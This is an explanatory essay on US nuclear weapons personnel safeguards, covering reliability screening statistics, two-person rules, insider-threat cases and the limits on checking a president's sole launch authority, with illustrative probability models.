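The rules alone don't show how strong this effect is. A candidate can keep her doubts to herself, and some commanders may welcome an officer who thinks about the law. An officer who refused a plainly illegal order could also argue that she was being loyal, because allegiance to the United States isn't the same as obedience to a president. But no step in the screening tests for a willingness to refuse.

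A commander who expected the lieutenant to object to something could also remove her beforehand for loss of confidence, without mentioning the objection. The Air Force tells commanders not to remove people solely to avoid risk or to manage assignments, and the reviewing official has to agree to the removal. Both safeguards depend on people in the same chain of command, so they would help against one vindictive commander but not much against pressure from higher up.

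### Where certification stops

The manual's list of typical positions includes unit commanders, so the squadron, group and wing commanders above the lieutenant all hold critical positions if their units have nuclear weapons to deliver. Each certifying official must also pass the screening before certifying anyone else.

Air Force commanders above the wing can certify others under the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) without being certified themselves, unless their own position requires it. A reviewing official whose only PRP task is to appoint and certify a certifying official doesn't need certification either.

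High rank alone doesn't exempt an officer. Generals and admirals who serve on the aircraft that can launch Minuteman missiles need certification at the critical level. The head of US Strategic Command, which is in charge of the nuclear forces, certifies those whose regular jobs don't already require certification. If the head of an Air Force major command needs certification, the service's vice chief of staff certifies them.

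The Defense Department's personnel reliability manual applies only to organizations within the department, so it doesn't cover the president, even though the president can order a launch and fits the department's description of someone in a critical position better than anyone else. The department doesn't separately state that the president is exempt.

It is less clear whether senior civilians in the department need certification. The manual applies to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, but requires certification only for people in designated positions. Its examples include civilians and contractors who handle codes or launch messages, but not the secretary or the secretary's deputies. Nothing in the manual suggests that the secretary's post is designated. A separate classified directive covers some command-and-control positions, so the public list may be incomplete.

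Extending the PRP to a president would be hard because the program needs a superior who sees the person often and can take them off duty, and the president has none. An officer with the power to suspend a president from nuclear duties could partly undo an election, which many people would find more alarming than leaving the president outside the program. The staff who prepare and distribute the materials for authenticating the president's order do need certification, and the department classifies their jobs as critical positions.

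## How well do pairing and vetting stop a rogue individual?

Pairing and vetting work fairly well against someone who is drunk, careless or acting on impulse. They work less well against someone who hides a plan, and they can fail completely when both partners make the same mistake. The evidence is indirect, because nobody can test these safeguards by planting rogue officers in missile crews.

### How many people commanders remove

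In *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (1991), Herbert Abrams, a physician at Stanford University, collected the Defense Department's annual figures for the PRP from 1975 to 1990.

| Year | People decertified | People certified | Share decertified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 5,128 | 119,625 | 4.3% |
| 1976 | 4,966 | 115,855 | 4.3% |
| 1977 | 4,973 | 118,988 | 4.2% |
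| 1978 | 5,797 | 116,253 | 5.0% |
| 1979 | 5,712 | 119,198 | 4.8% |
| 1980 | 5,327 | 114,028 | 4.7% |
| 1981 | 5,235 | 109,025 | 4.8% |
| 1982 | 5,210 | 105,288 | 4.9% |
| 1983 | 5,085 | 104,772 | 4.9% |
| 1984 | 3,766 | 103,832 | 3.6% |
| 1985 | 3,293 | 101,598 | 3.2% |
| 1986 | 2,531 | 97,693 | 2.6% |
| 1987 | 2,524 | 94,321 | 2.7% |
| 1988 | 2,294 | 82,736 | 2.8% |
| 1989 | 2,392 | 76,588 | 3.1% |
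| 1990 | 1,900 | 66,510 | 2.9% |

Over these sixteen years commanders withdrew certification 66,133 times, or from about four in every hundred certified people per year. At that rate, someone who spent four years in nuclear work had roughly a 15 percent chance of losing certification, although some people were surely much likelier to lose it than others. The official reasons were:

| Reason | Decertifications, 1975–1990 | Share |
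|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 | 30% |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 | 20% |
| Court-martial, serious conviction or contempt for authority | 10,660 | 16% |
| Poor attitude or lack of motivation (1978–1989) | 10,132 | 15% |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 | 10% |
| Negligence | 5,146 | 8% |

The program shrank by 44 percent, which Abrams attributes mainly to fewer weapons, fewer storage sites and more automated security. The share of people removed also fell. Abrams thinks drug testing was the main cause, because removals for drugs fell after the military adopted a "zero tolerance" policy in 1981, while removals for alcohol rose.

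*Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, gives similar numbers. About 66,500 people were in the program in 1990, including 1,800 civilians, and commanders permanently removed fewer than 4 percent a year.

Later figures are less complete. According to Whiteman Air Force Base's *AF improves its Personnel Reliability Program*, more than 12,000 Air Force people were in the program in 2012, and bases spent nearly 38,000 hours running it. That is only about three hours per person, though it presumably excludes duty time lost to suspensions. The next year the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, complained that the program was "mired in bureaucratic excesses", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bottom Line*. The Air Force revised its version of the Department of Defense manual in 2024, with the stated aim of letting commanders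 make these decisions more efficiently.

### What a removal measures

A decertification means that a commander stopped trusting someone with nuclear duties. It isn't evidence that the person would have misused a weapon. None of the six categories covers attempted misuse, and the largest is drug use, which could mean anything from occasional marijuana use to heroin.

The removal rate also doesn't clearly show how well the program works. A low rate could mean that the force is reliable or that checks are lax. Abrams considered whether lax checks explained the rate's fall in the 1980s and found no evidence that they did, but the totals alone can't rule it out.

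Some drug cases from that period show how an unreliable person could stay certified. *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1986) describes what congressional investigators found in 1982. Four people were selling marijuana in an Army nuclear missile battalion, and the couple who ran the business said that 125 others in the unit were users. Of these, 23 were in the PRP and stayed in it because the Army lacked hard evidence against them. At another Army missile site, a company commander spent three months ignoring a subordinate's request for a drug detection program, knowing that replacements for certified soldiers were scarce. On a base in Germany, police arrested a nuclear weapons guard for smoking hashish while walking his post.

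Drug testing made such drug use harder, but people adapt to tests. In *Why Mistakes Happen Even When the Stakes Are High* (2001), the economist Lloyd Dumas points out that the military had no affordable way to screen large numbers of urine samples for LSD. He suspects that the campaign against other drugs may have pushed some people towards it. Almost 16,000 active-duty personnel had taken a hallucinogen in the previous year, according to estimates from a 1995 survey. That figure covers the whole military, and nobody has published one for the nuclear force alone.

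Commanders removed 1,900 people from nuclear duty over the course of 1990. Abrams concluded that at least that many unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time, but this doesn't follow from a yearly total. If each of them had been unreliable for three months before removal, about 475 would have been on duty at any given moment. The people nobody caught would add to that, but the statistics don't show how many there were.

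### Ten dangerous people among ten thousand

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people hold nuclear jobs and 10 of them are dangerous. A screening test catches 80 percent of dangerous people and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else.

The test catches 8 of the 10 dangerous people, but it also flags 5 percent of the 9,990 harmless ones, or about 500 people. Only about one in 63 of those flagged is dangerous. Removing everyone flagged would cut the workforce by about a twentieth and still leave two dangerous people in place.

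A second test doesn't fix this. If the commander gives another test of the same quality to the 508 people who failed the first, the false alarms fall to about 25, but the two tests together miss nearly 4 of the 10 dangerous people. Because dangerous people are rare, even a small error rate among harmless people produces far more false alarms than real threats. Nearly everyone the Defense Department removes is probably harmless, which is a good reason for it not to treat removal as a punishment.

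Nobody knows how accurate the screening is. Its misses are easier to find than its successes, because when the program removes someone in time, nothing happens. The best-known misses happened at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, where 1,024 certified people looked after about 1,700 nuclear weapons. In January 1989 an 18-year-old Marine shot himself in a guard tower there. That July, a technician who would have helped fire the submarine Alaska's missiles murdered an elderly couple. Six months later a technician from another submarine, the Michigan, killed two crewmates, a pawnshop clerk and then himself. The Marine and both technicians were certified, and Abrams writes that recent reviews had found no reason to revoke their certification.

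In two of the cases, colleagues had seen warning signs. The Marine had talked about suicide and reincarnation, but GAO reports that his fellow servicemen didn't report it because he was always "joking around". The Michigan technician's peers knew that he drank heavily, carried an unauthorized handgun and talked about having no problem killing anyone. A Pentagon official told GAO that peer reporting was "rarely a factor" in alerting supervisors. At the time, the department was drafting a rule to make reporting an explicit duty.

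The Alaska case is more discouraging in a way, because a Navy review of the technician's records reportedly found nothing wrong with the screening. The program can miss a murderer even when no one makes a mistake. However, none of the three tried to misuse a nuclear weapon, and a base that made national news for a cluster of killings isn't representative of the force.

Even when people notice warning signs, they may have reasons to pass the problem on. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan 2014) describes the case of the Army psychiatrist who killed thirteen people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. He had defended suicide bombing to colleagues and supervisors for years, yet every formal evaluation he received was positive, the sort of glowing review officers call "packaged for export". Removing him would have taken a lot of paperwork, and he was about to transfer to another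 base anyway.

Bunn and Sagan also cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 97 percent of whom had already worried supervisors or coworkers. The researchers studied only people who went on to commit sabotage, so they couldn't measure the false alarm rate, or how often harmless employees also worried someone. False alarms cause most of the difficulty in the example of the 10,000.

### The arithmetic of pairs

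Pairing avoids much of this problem because it applies to everyone, so nobody has to know in advance who is dangerous and nobody is wrongly flagged.

Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a one in a thousand chance of going rogue in a given year. If the two partners' chances are independent, the chance that both go rogue that year is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, compared with one in a thousand for a person working alone.

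If 5 percent of each person's risk comes from causes that strike both partners together, such as a blackmailer who threatens both families, the shared risk is 5 percent of 0.001, or 0.00005. The chance that both partners go bad separately adds 0.00095 × 0.00095, or about 0.0000009. The total is about 0.000051, roughly fifty times what it would be if the partners' risks were fully independent. In a force of 5,000 pairs, that raises the expected rate from one corrupt pair every 200 years to one every four years.

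A third person wouldn't help much if the shared cause affected all three. The chance that all three went rogue independently would be less than one in a billion, but the 0.00005 chance from the shared cause would remain. Reducing the shared part from 5 percent to 1 percent would make a pair nearly five times safer.

The calculation so far also assumes that an honest partner always notices a wrong act. If an honest partner misses one in ten, the chance that a pair includes a lone rogue who succeeds is about 2 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 0.0002, because either partner might be the rogue.

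| Illustrative assumption | Chance that a pair fails in a year |
|---|---|
| Independent partners, and an honest one always notices | 0.000001 |
| 5% of the risk strikes both partners | about 0.00005 |
| Independent partners, but an honest one misses one wrong act in ten | about 0.0002 |

All of these inputs are invented, so the results aren't estimates of the real risk. But the comparison shows that inattention could easily matter more than conspiracy, and that small departures from the ideal wipe out most of the thousandfold gain. The arithmetic also assumes that one person can't do the task alone, which Blaze doubted was true at the old Titan sites.

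Partners in nuclear work could fail together because they work the same shifts in the same place, so a tired officer may well be relying on an equally tired partner. Dumas lists boredom, isolation, stress, disrupted sleep and habit as threats to reliability, and argues that groups sometimes behave less reliably than individuals. In the 1986 paper, Abrams notes that missile officers spent up to a year of a four-year tour in underground launch centers. Submarine crews worked on an 18-hour cycle, which the human body can't adjust to.

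### Minot and Malmstrom

The clearest example of many people missing the same thing happened on 29 August 2007 at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota, where airmen mistakenly loaded six cruise missiles carrying live nuclear warheads onto a B-52 bomber. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, the crew had several chances to check whether the missiles were armed, but nobody followed the procedure for doing so. The aircraft stood unguarded overnight, flew 1,500 miles to Louisiana, and stood unguarded for another nine hours before a maintenance crew realized it was carrying nuclear weapons. Nobody in the Air Force knew for 36 hours that the weapons were missing.

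Nobody at Minot was a rogue, but the controls that failed there are the same ones that are supposed to catch a rogue. The checks depended on people who all expected to see unarmed missiles, so if one of them had planned the switch, the others would apparently have missed it and become unwitting accomplices. Dumas describes a similar lapse in the 1980s, when a British fighter pilot on an exercise forgot that he was carrying live missiles. He followed the routine of eight years of training flights and shot down a Royal Air Force jet.

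There were also warning signs before Minot. In 2003, half of the Air Force's nuclear units failed their safety and security inspections, even though they knew the inspectors were coming.

In January 2014, the Air Force disclosed that dozens of missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on their monthly proficiency tests or had known about it and kept quiet. Investigators discovered the cheating while looking into illegal drugs. Many officers believed they needed near-perfect scores to get promoted, so they were all under the same pressure.

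Cheating on a test is very different from launching a missile. Some officers probably thought the tests were a pointless ritual and would have behaved quite differently with a real weapon at stake. A launch also requires a code and a second crew's vote, which officers can't get by copying test answers. But the reliability program depends on certified people reporting each other's misconduct, and dozens of them had kept the cheating secret. The two-person rule also depends on people being willing to object to a colleague.

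Senior officers had missed the signs as well. The Defense Science Board's April 2013 report had criticized the reliability program but also reported "improved morale" in the nuclear force. According to PBS, General Mark Welsh, the head of the Air Force, wrote to other generals that the findings gave no reason to suspect "a larger, hidden problem".

There were visible signs of trouble in the missile force. An Associated Press timeline (2014) includes a failed safety and security inspection at Malmstrom and two incidents in which launch officers opened the blast door of their control center while their partners slept. A draft RAND study found that important members of the force felt burned out, and that its court-martial rate in 2011 and 2012 was more than twice that of the Air Force as a whole. Commanders may have been stricter with missile crews, but a high court-martial rate is still surprising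 among people who had passed extra screening.

### When two insiders cooperate

The two-person rule forces a rogue to find an accomplice, which nuclear security experts tend to think is very hard. Bunn and Sagan describe a survey of experts from most of the countries that hold weapons-grade material. Most of those surveyed rated a single insider as a highly credible threat, but none gave that rating to a group of insiders.

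Evidence from ordinary crime suggests that this is too optimistic. *NC3 Insider Threats* (Schouten 2019) describes a 1990 report for the Department of Energy in which Bruce Hoffman and colleagues studied 62 insider crimes in other industries to learn what might happen at a nuclear site. Bunn and Sagan cite its finding that conspiracies among insiders made up about 10 percent of the crimes in one database.

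That 10 percent is a rough guide at best. Among insiders who conspired with each other, 92 percent were after money, a percentage that requires at least 12 cases. Twelve would be nearly a fifth of the 62, so the two percentages may come from different sets of cases. More importantly, many of the thieves could probably have acted alone. Under a two-person rule, a thief has to recruit someone or give up, so you would expect fewer thefts but a larger share of conspiracies among them.

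In 1998, a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. Russia's security service said it had foiled the plot. According to Bunn and Sagan, insiders took part in every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. One of these insiders, Leonid Smirnov, had worked at a Russian plant for many years when he took 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from it in 1992.

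An accomplice can be coerced. In 2004, thieves stole about £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. Opening the vault took two managers, so the thieves went to both managers' homes dressed as policemen, took their families hostage and forced the managers to help. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part, but the court acquitted him. The threat to both families is almost exactly the shared cause in the pairing example. Vetting would have made no difference, because even an honest person might open a vault to save their family.

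Vetting is best placed to notice financial motives, since investigators can look at debts and unexplained wealth. In the 1990 report, money drove 85 percent of insiders who worked with outsiders and 68 percent of those who acted alone. Most of the other lone insiders were angry at their employer or otherwise emotionally disturbed. But motives change over time. Schouten also describes a Defense Department study of American spies, in which 74 percent of those in the 1980s spied for money alone. Between 1990 and 2007 the figure was 7 percent, and 57 percent spied because of divided loyalties. A vetting program focused on finances would have missed the most common motive in the later period.

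Insiders can also check whether they are under suspicion and avoid screening. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether he was being investigated. He also avoided jobs that would have required a polygraph.

### When more guards make things worse

In a 2004 paper, Sagan argued against automatically adding people in response to these problems, because larger nuclear security forces may produce less security. Bunn and Sagan repeat the warning. In one database, guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

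The main example is the assassination of Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister. In June 1984 Gandhi sent the army against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. After death threats, officials added security staff at the prime minister's residence, mainly to stop an attack from outside. Some officials wanted to move the Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, but Gandhi refused, asking how a leader who removed people of one community could claim to be secular. On 31 October two of the Sikh bodyguards, a long-serving favorite and a newly added guard, killed Gandhi.

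Whether an extra person helps depends on what that person can do alone. Suppose again that each guard has a 0.001 chance of going rogue in a year. If any single guard can reach the weapon and cause harm, the yearly risk is about 1 percent with ten guards and about 2 percent with twenty. If two guards must act together, adding a person who must also approve the act lowers the risk. Adding a person who can stand in for either guard raises it, because a rogue has more potential accomplices to choose from.

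Adding people can also lead each of them to do less. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through four layers of fences at the Y-12 site in Tennessee, where the United States stores enough highly enriched uranium for thousands of weapons. They set off several alarms and hammered for some time on the wall of the storage building. The site had plenty of guards, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards no longer checked every alarm. The armed guards inside heard the hammering and assumed it was construction work, although it was before dawn.

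Technical substitutes for a second person also have limits. The Air Force sometimes accepts a numbered seal and a phone call in place of one of the two people at a launch center's door. Bunn and Sagan cite tests of 120 kinds of tamper-evident seal. The testers could defeat every kind without the usual inspection noticing, in about five minutes on average. Seals are still useful as one layer among several, but a knowledgeable insider has the best chance of defeating them.

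### No unauthorized detonation so far

Defenders of the system reply that there has been no known unauthorized nuclear detonation anywhere, even though hundreds of thousands of people have worked around these weapons over the decades and some of them were drunk, suicidal or murderous. That record is some evidence in the system's favor.

The absence of any unauthorized detonation counts for less than it first appears to. If the chance of one had been 1 in 100 every year since 1960, the odds of reaching 2026 without one would still have been slightly better than even. At 1 in 20, they would have been about 3 percent. The record is therefore strong evidence against a yearly risk of 1 in 20 but weak evidence against 1 in 100. It is too short to show whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, and that difference matters a great deal when one weapon can destroy a city.

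The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that several things usually have to go wrong at once for a near miss to become a disaster, and in most past incidents only one or two did. But protections can lapse temporarily by accident. In October 2010, a badly installed circuit card cut off a launch center in Wyoming from its 50 missiles for nearly an hour. Blair, the former launch officer, worried mostly that the other launch centers could not detect and cancel an unauthorized launch during that time.

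It is also hard to say how much of the credit belongs to vetting and pairing. A rogue Minuteman officer needed a code and a second crew as well as a partner, and most people never want to start a nuclear war. American missile submarines are a better test because, as of 1991, according to Abrams, their missiles had no coded locks, and the captain and several officers could physically have launched them without permission from anyone ashore. For decades, the safeguards were the vetting of those officers and the need for several of them to agree. No crew ever launched without permission, but it is unknown whether any would have done so without those safeguards, and quite possibly none would have.

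## What can a custodian do when the order comes from the top?

American submarine crews lost the physical ability to launch on their own in 1997, when the Defense Department finished fitting coded devices to their missiles. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, lists this among the last steps in a long withdrawal of launch powers from the military. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower had given certain commanders advance permission to answer a major attack with nuclear weapons if they couldn't reach him in time. From 1957 to 1968, standing orders called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Later presidents took these powers back as warning systems and communications improved.

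The president has sole authority to order nuclear use, without anyone else's consent. The National Security Council adopted this principle in 1948, and the Defense Department restated it in 2024. Its usual legal basis is the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) says it also reflects ordinary statutes, including one that lets the president direct civilian agencies to deliver weapons to the military. This matters for reform because Congress can amend a statute far more easily than the Constitution.

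### From the president to the crew

Peter Feaver, the political scientist behind the phrase "always/never dilemma", distinguishes cases in which the military wakes the president from cases in which the president wakes the military. The system's designers mostly had the first case in mind, in the form of a surprise attack. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. Detecting the attack and sending out orders take up part of that time, so the president might have less than ten minutes to decide.

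Suppose the president decides on a nuclear strike when the United States is not under attack. A military aide, usually a major or a lieutenant commander, is always nearby with a briefcase known as the "football", which holds communications equipment and a book of prepared strike options. The president picks an option or asks for a new one, and contacts a command center, most likely the one at the Pentagon.

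The president then has to prove their identity using a code from a plastic card called the "biscuit". These so-called nuclear codes only show that the caller is the president and can't unlock a weapon. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his card for months, and the FBI recovered Ronald Reagan's from a hospital trash can after the 1981 assassination attempt.

The command center turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. According to Knight-Boyle, this step could take as little as a minute. The crews compare the message with the codes in their safes. Minuteman missiles could launch about two minutes after the crews receive the order and submarine missiles after about 15 minutes, and nobody can recall either kind after launch.

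The biscuit and the crews' codes only verify identity, so neither shows that a second person agrees with the order. The president would normally consult advisers on a conference call, but can ignore them or leave them out.

The president does not need the defense secretary's agreement to order a nuclear launch. Many people think otherwise because the secretary helps prepare the war plans, would probably join the call, and sits between the president and the commanders in the ordinary chain of command. But the secretary might not be reachable, and the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, states that the president needs no concurrence from military leaders or Congress and that neither can overrule the order. Senator Tom Udall said at a 2017 hearing that the president is the only exception to the two-person rule in the nuclear chain of command.

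### Major Hering's question

In late 1973, while Richard Nixon was president, Major Harold Hering was training for Minuteman duty at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. He had flown with the Air Force's rescue service in Vietnam and was expecting a promotion. He asked how he could know that an order to launch his missiles "came from a sane president".

The Air Force pulled Hering out of training. When he didn't get an answer that satisfied him, he asked for other duties, but the Air Force moved to discharge him for "failure to demonstrate acceptable qualities of leadership". Hering appealed to a board of inquiry, where the Air Force argued that an officer carrying out a launch order had no need to know whether it was lawful. He replied, "I do have a need to know, because I am a human being." In January 1975 the board recommended his discharge, and his career ended that year. He became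 a long-haul truck driver and later a counselor. Ron Rosenbaum, the journalist who publicized the case, wrote in Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) that Hering had sacrificed his career to ask a "Forbidden Question".

General Russell Dougherty later claimed that Hering had always attached his own conditions to turning the key. Hering insisted that he had committed to following orders, though with a troubled conscience if nobody would tell him what checks existed on the president. Their accounts differ on whether the Air Force removed Hering for reserving the right to refuse or for asking about those checks.

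The Air Force had a point, since an officer in an underground capsule can't assess a president's state of mind, and crews who paused to question it might weaken deterrence. But that is a reason to put the check higher up, and Hering wanted to know whether there was one. Advisers might object to a launch order, but nobody could veto it.

This one case from half a century ago doesn't show how the Air Force would treat the same question today. It does show that the worry about candidates who voice doubts, which the current screening rules leave to a commander's judgment, is more than hypothetical. Other trainees could see how asking the question had hurt him.

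### The duty to refuse

US military law requires service members to obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones. Disobeying a lawful order can bring up to five years' confinement in peacetime and death in wartime, so an officer who refuses an order risks severe punishment if they are wrong about the law.

A nuclear strike has to meet the same legal tests as any other attack. It must serve a real military purpose (necessity), it must not target civilians (distinction), and the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain (proportionality). General Robert Kehler, who ran US Strategic Command from 2011 to 2013, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 2017 that the military "does not blindly follow orders" (*Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 2019).

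A few days after the hearing, General John Hyten, who then held Kehler's former post, said how he would refuse an illegal launch order. He said he would tell the president that the order was illegal, the president would ask what would be legal, and they would work out some options (Insinna, 2017, *Head of US nuke operations would push back on illegal launch order*).

This is reassuring only if the president accepts the correction. Kehler told the senators that if an order hadn't gone through the proper process, he would have said he had a question and wasn't ready to proceed. When Senator Ron Johnson asked what would happen next, Kehler admitted that he didn't know exactly.

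Brian McKeon, a former senior Pentagon official, said the president could tell the defense secretary to order the commander to comply. If the commander still resisted, the president could replace the secretary or the commander. McKeon thought this would be a real constitutional crisis, and he is surely right, but the president could still overcome the commander's refusal this way.

Many terrible orders could also be legal. Senator Todd Young asked what legal standard an officer should apply when judging necessity or proportionality, and neither McKeon nor Kehler could name one. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Knight-Boyle that a strike killing 7 million Russian civilians could be proportionate if it would save 170 million Americans, though the president's side would have to show that it would. Weaver isn't very worried about a president who goes mad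 on an ordinary day, but he sees little protection against one who is erratic during a war.

The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. An officer could still prevent a catastrophe without disobeying anyone, for example by persuading the president to target a remote military base instead of a city.

A missile crew can't do even that much. Kehler, who spent a lot of time in launch centers early in his career, told the senators that he had no way to know whether a target was legal and relied on the people above him. McKeon said the system is designed so that a 23-year-old lieutenant doesn't have to decide.

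Lawyers review the prepared strike options, which gives a crew some reason to trust those options. But a strike that would be lawful in response to an attack could be a crime if unprovoked, and the crew's orders would not include the reasons in either case. The people with enough information to object are the senior officers at the command center and probably the head of Strategic Command. Everyone in uniform has a duty to refuse an unlawful order, but in practice perhaps only a handful could act on it.

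### Schlesinger and Milley

On two known occasions, senior officials have tried to improvise a check of their own.

In 1974, as the Watergate scandal worsened, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told military leaders to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before carrying out a nuclear order from President Nixon. Just Security's *Repairing and Strengthening Norms of Nuclear Restraint* (2022) calls the accounts second-hand but plausible, given Nixon's mental state.

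Schlesinger had no legal authority to give this instruction. Officers would have had to choose between a valid presidential order and an informal instruction from someone who couldn't countermand it, and nobody knows which they would have followed. His instruction would also have given two unelected men a veto without the public's knowledge.

On 8 January 2021, two days after a crowd attacked the US Capitol, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. She was worried that President Trump might do something reckless in his last days in office. Around that time Milley advised officers in the nuclear command system to call him if a launch order came. He also phoned his Chinese counterpart to say that the United States wasn't planning an attack.

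Milley later wrote in a memo to Congress that the chairman belongs to the "chain of communication" but not the "chain of command". If the president ordered a launch, the chairman would join the conference to help authenticate the order and make sure the president was "fully informed".

If that's all Milley meant, he was asking officers to follow the normal procedure, which gives the chairman no power to stop a launch. If he meant more, the country's top military officer was putting himself between an elected president and the nuclear forces without legal authority. That would be a bad precedent, even if some people were grateful to him, because the next general to do it might have worse judgment than the president.

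Knight-Boyle quotes a similar objection from the legal scholar Matthew Waxman and the political scientist Richard Betts, who call relying on military disobedience without clear legal backing "unreliable and fraught with bad constitutional and policy implications". It seems right that a check shouldn't depend on whether a particular secretary or general is brave enough to exceed his authority.

### The argument in 2026

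The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, revived the question. In April, Larry Johnson, a retired CIA analyst, claimed that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had stopped Trump from using the nuclear codes. IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* reports that no evidence supports the story and that it conflicts with established procedure. The identification card is either on the president or in the aide's briefcase, so it's unclear what the chairman could have withheld.

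The following month, Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, argued that the war had raised the risk of nuclear use by a president with many of the psychological characteristics that might lead to it. They called on military and civilian leaders to take notice. In September, Rasmussen and Kwan (2026) argued in *Who Checks the President?* that checking contentious policies is a job for elected officials, constitutional institutions and the public, not the military.

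Rasmussen and Kwan's principle works well for a policy that takes months, because voters, courts and Congress have time to respond. A launch order takes minutes. Once a president has given one, only the officers handling it can stop it, unless Congress has already given someone else the power to do so. So the principle is an argument for Congress to act in advance. If Congress doesn't, keeping officers out of politics means accepting that nobody will check the order.

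Slovic and McDermott's appeal to senior officials has a different weakness, which is that a president can replace most of them.

### A model of refusal

Suppose, for illustration, that each officer has a 10 percent chance of refusing an order, independently of the other. A pair carries out the order only if both officers comply, which happens 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9). The pair therefore blocks the order 19 percent of the time, nearly twice as often as one officer alone.

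If the same order goes to five independent pairs, any one of which can carry it out, the order is blocked only if all five refuse. The chance of that is 0.19 to the fifth power, or about 0.025 percent, so the order is almost certain to go through even though ten officers are involved instead of two.

The table adds a few other arrangements, and a more stubborn group of officers who each refuse half the time.

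| Arrangement | Order blocked if each officer refuses 10% of the time | Order blocked if each refuses 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 10% | 50% |
| One pair, both must act | 19% | 75% |
| Five pairs, any one is enough | 0.025% | 24% |
| Five pairs, any two are enough | 0.55% | 63% |
| Five pairs, all must act | 65% | 99.9% |

The fourth row is closest to a Minuteman squadron, which requires two votes. The outcome also depends on which officers refuse. Knight-Boyle notes that six could refuse and the missiles would still launch, which happens if the six make up three whole crews. Four officers in four different crews would block the vote.

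The third and last rows use the same ten officers and differ only in the rule. The officers block the order 65 percent of the time if the rule treats them as additional approvers, and almost never if it treats them as substitutes for each other.

Officers' decisions might not be independent. If something persuaded all of them that the president had lost his mind, they might all refuse, and adding more pairs wouldn't do much to get the order carried out. Shared causes made a rogue act more likely in the previous section's pairing example, but here they could make a bad order easier to stop. Officers would need shared information for that, though, and an underground crew receives only a 150-character message.

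A leader who can keep replacing people who refuse gets the same benefit as one with substitutes already on duty, even when the rules require a specific pair to act. If a pair refuses and the president can replace it, the chance that both pairs refuse is 0.19 × 0.19, or 3.6 percent. After four replacements, the chance that all five pairs refuse is 0.025 percent, the same as with five pairs from the start.

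This is why the ease of replacing refusers matters more than pairing. One officer who refuses half the time, and whom nobody can replace, stops the order 50 percent of the time. Five pairs of officers who each refuse half the time stop it only 24 percent of the time if one pair can replace another. Even if every general refused 90 percent of the time, a president who could ask ten of them would still find a willing one about 65 percent of the time.

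These numbers are invented, and replacing a general takes time. Each dismissal also alerts more people, including members of Congress. The delay could be valuable if no attack is on the way. But a president would presumably choose a replacement who was likely to say yes, so the second general would be less likely to refuse than the first.

Backup command posts could have a similar effect. The military keeps airborne ones ready so that an enemy can't cut off the president by destroying the Pentagon. In principle, a president might use one to get around an officer on the ground who refuses an order.

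A good check on a leader needs someone the leader can't dismiss or go around, such as an official with an independent mandate or a keyholder at another institution.

### Why the president decides alone

Sole authority began partly as a check on generals. Dumbacher writes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that President Truman introduced it to limit his generals' discretion at the end of the Second World War. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* also credits the current procedure with keeping the decision out of military hands. Voters choose the president knowing that the job includes this power, but they don't elect the head of Strategic Command.

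This is also the best argument against encouraging more refusals. At the 2017 hearing, Senator Marco Rubio warned against "bunker lawyers" throughout the chain of command who might disobey any order they disliked. Officers who can block a foolish war can also block a necessary defense, and if enough of them believed they had that right, the military would be making the decision.

Another argument, that a president can't wait for a committee to assemble, applies only when an attack is coming in and there are less than ten minutes to respond. Even then, the United States doesn't have to answer at once, because its submarines at sea could survive an attack and retaliate later. Dumbacher notes that presidents can choose to "ride out" a strike. The main reason to hurry is to save the land-based missiles, which an enemy could destroy in their silos.

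The objection about deterrence is harder to dismiss. If an enemy thinks the president might not get approval in time, an early attack could look more attractive. Allies without nuclear weapons also rely on American promises to defend them, which may include using nuclear weapons first against an overwhelming attack. Kehler told the senators that conflicting signals could weaken allies' confidence in those promises and confuse the nuclear forces at a critical moment.

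Requiring consent to a first strike would make a threat to strike first less believable, though no one knows how much that would matter. But an ally might feel safer knowing that one person couldn't start a nuclear war nearby.

### A second approver

Congress has considered limits on the president's sole authority to use nuclear weapons since at least 1972, when Senator William Fulbright tried to prohibit a president from using them without a declaration of war (Whitlark 2019). Whitlark urges caution before legislating oversight of that authority. More recent proposals differ on whose agreement the president would need.

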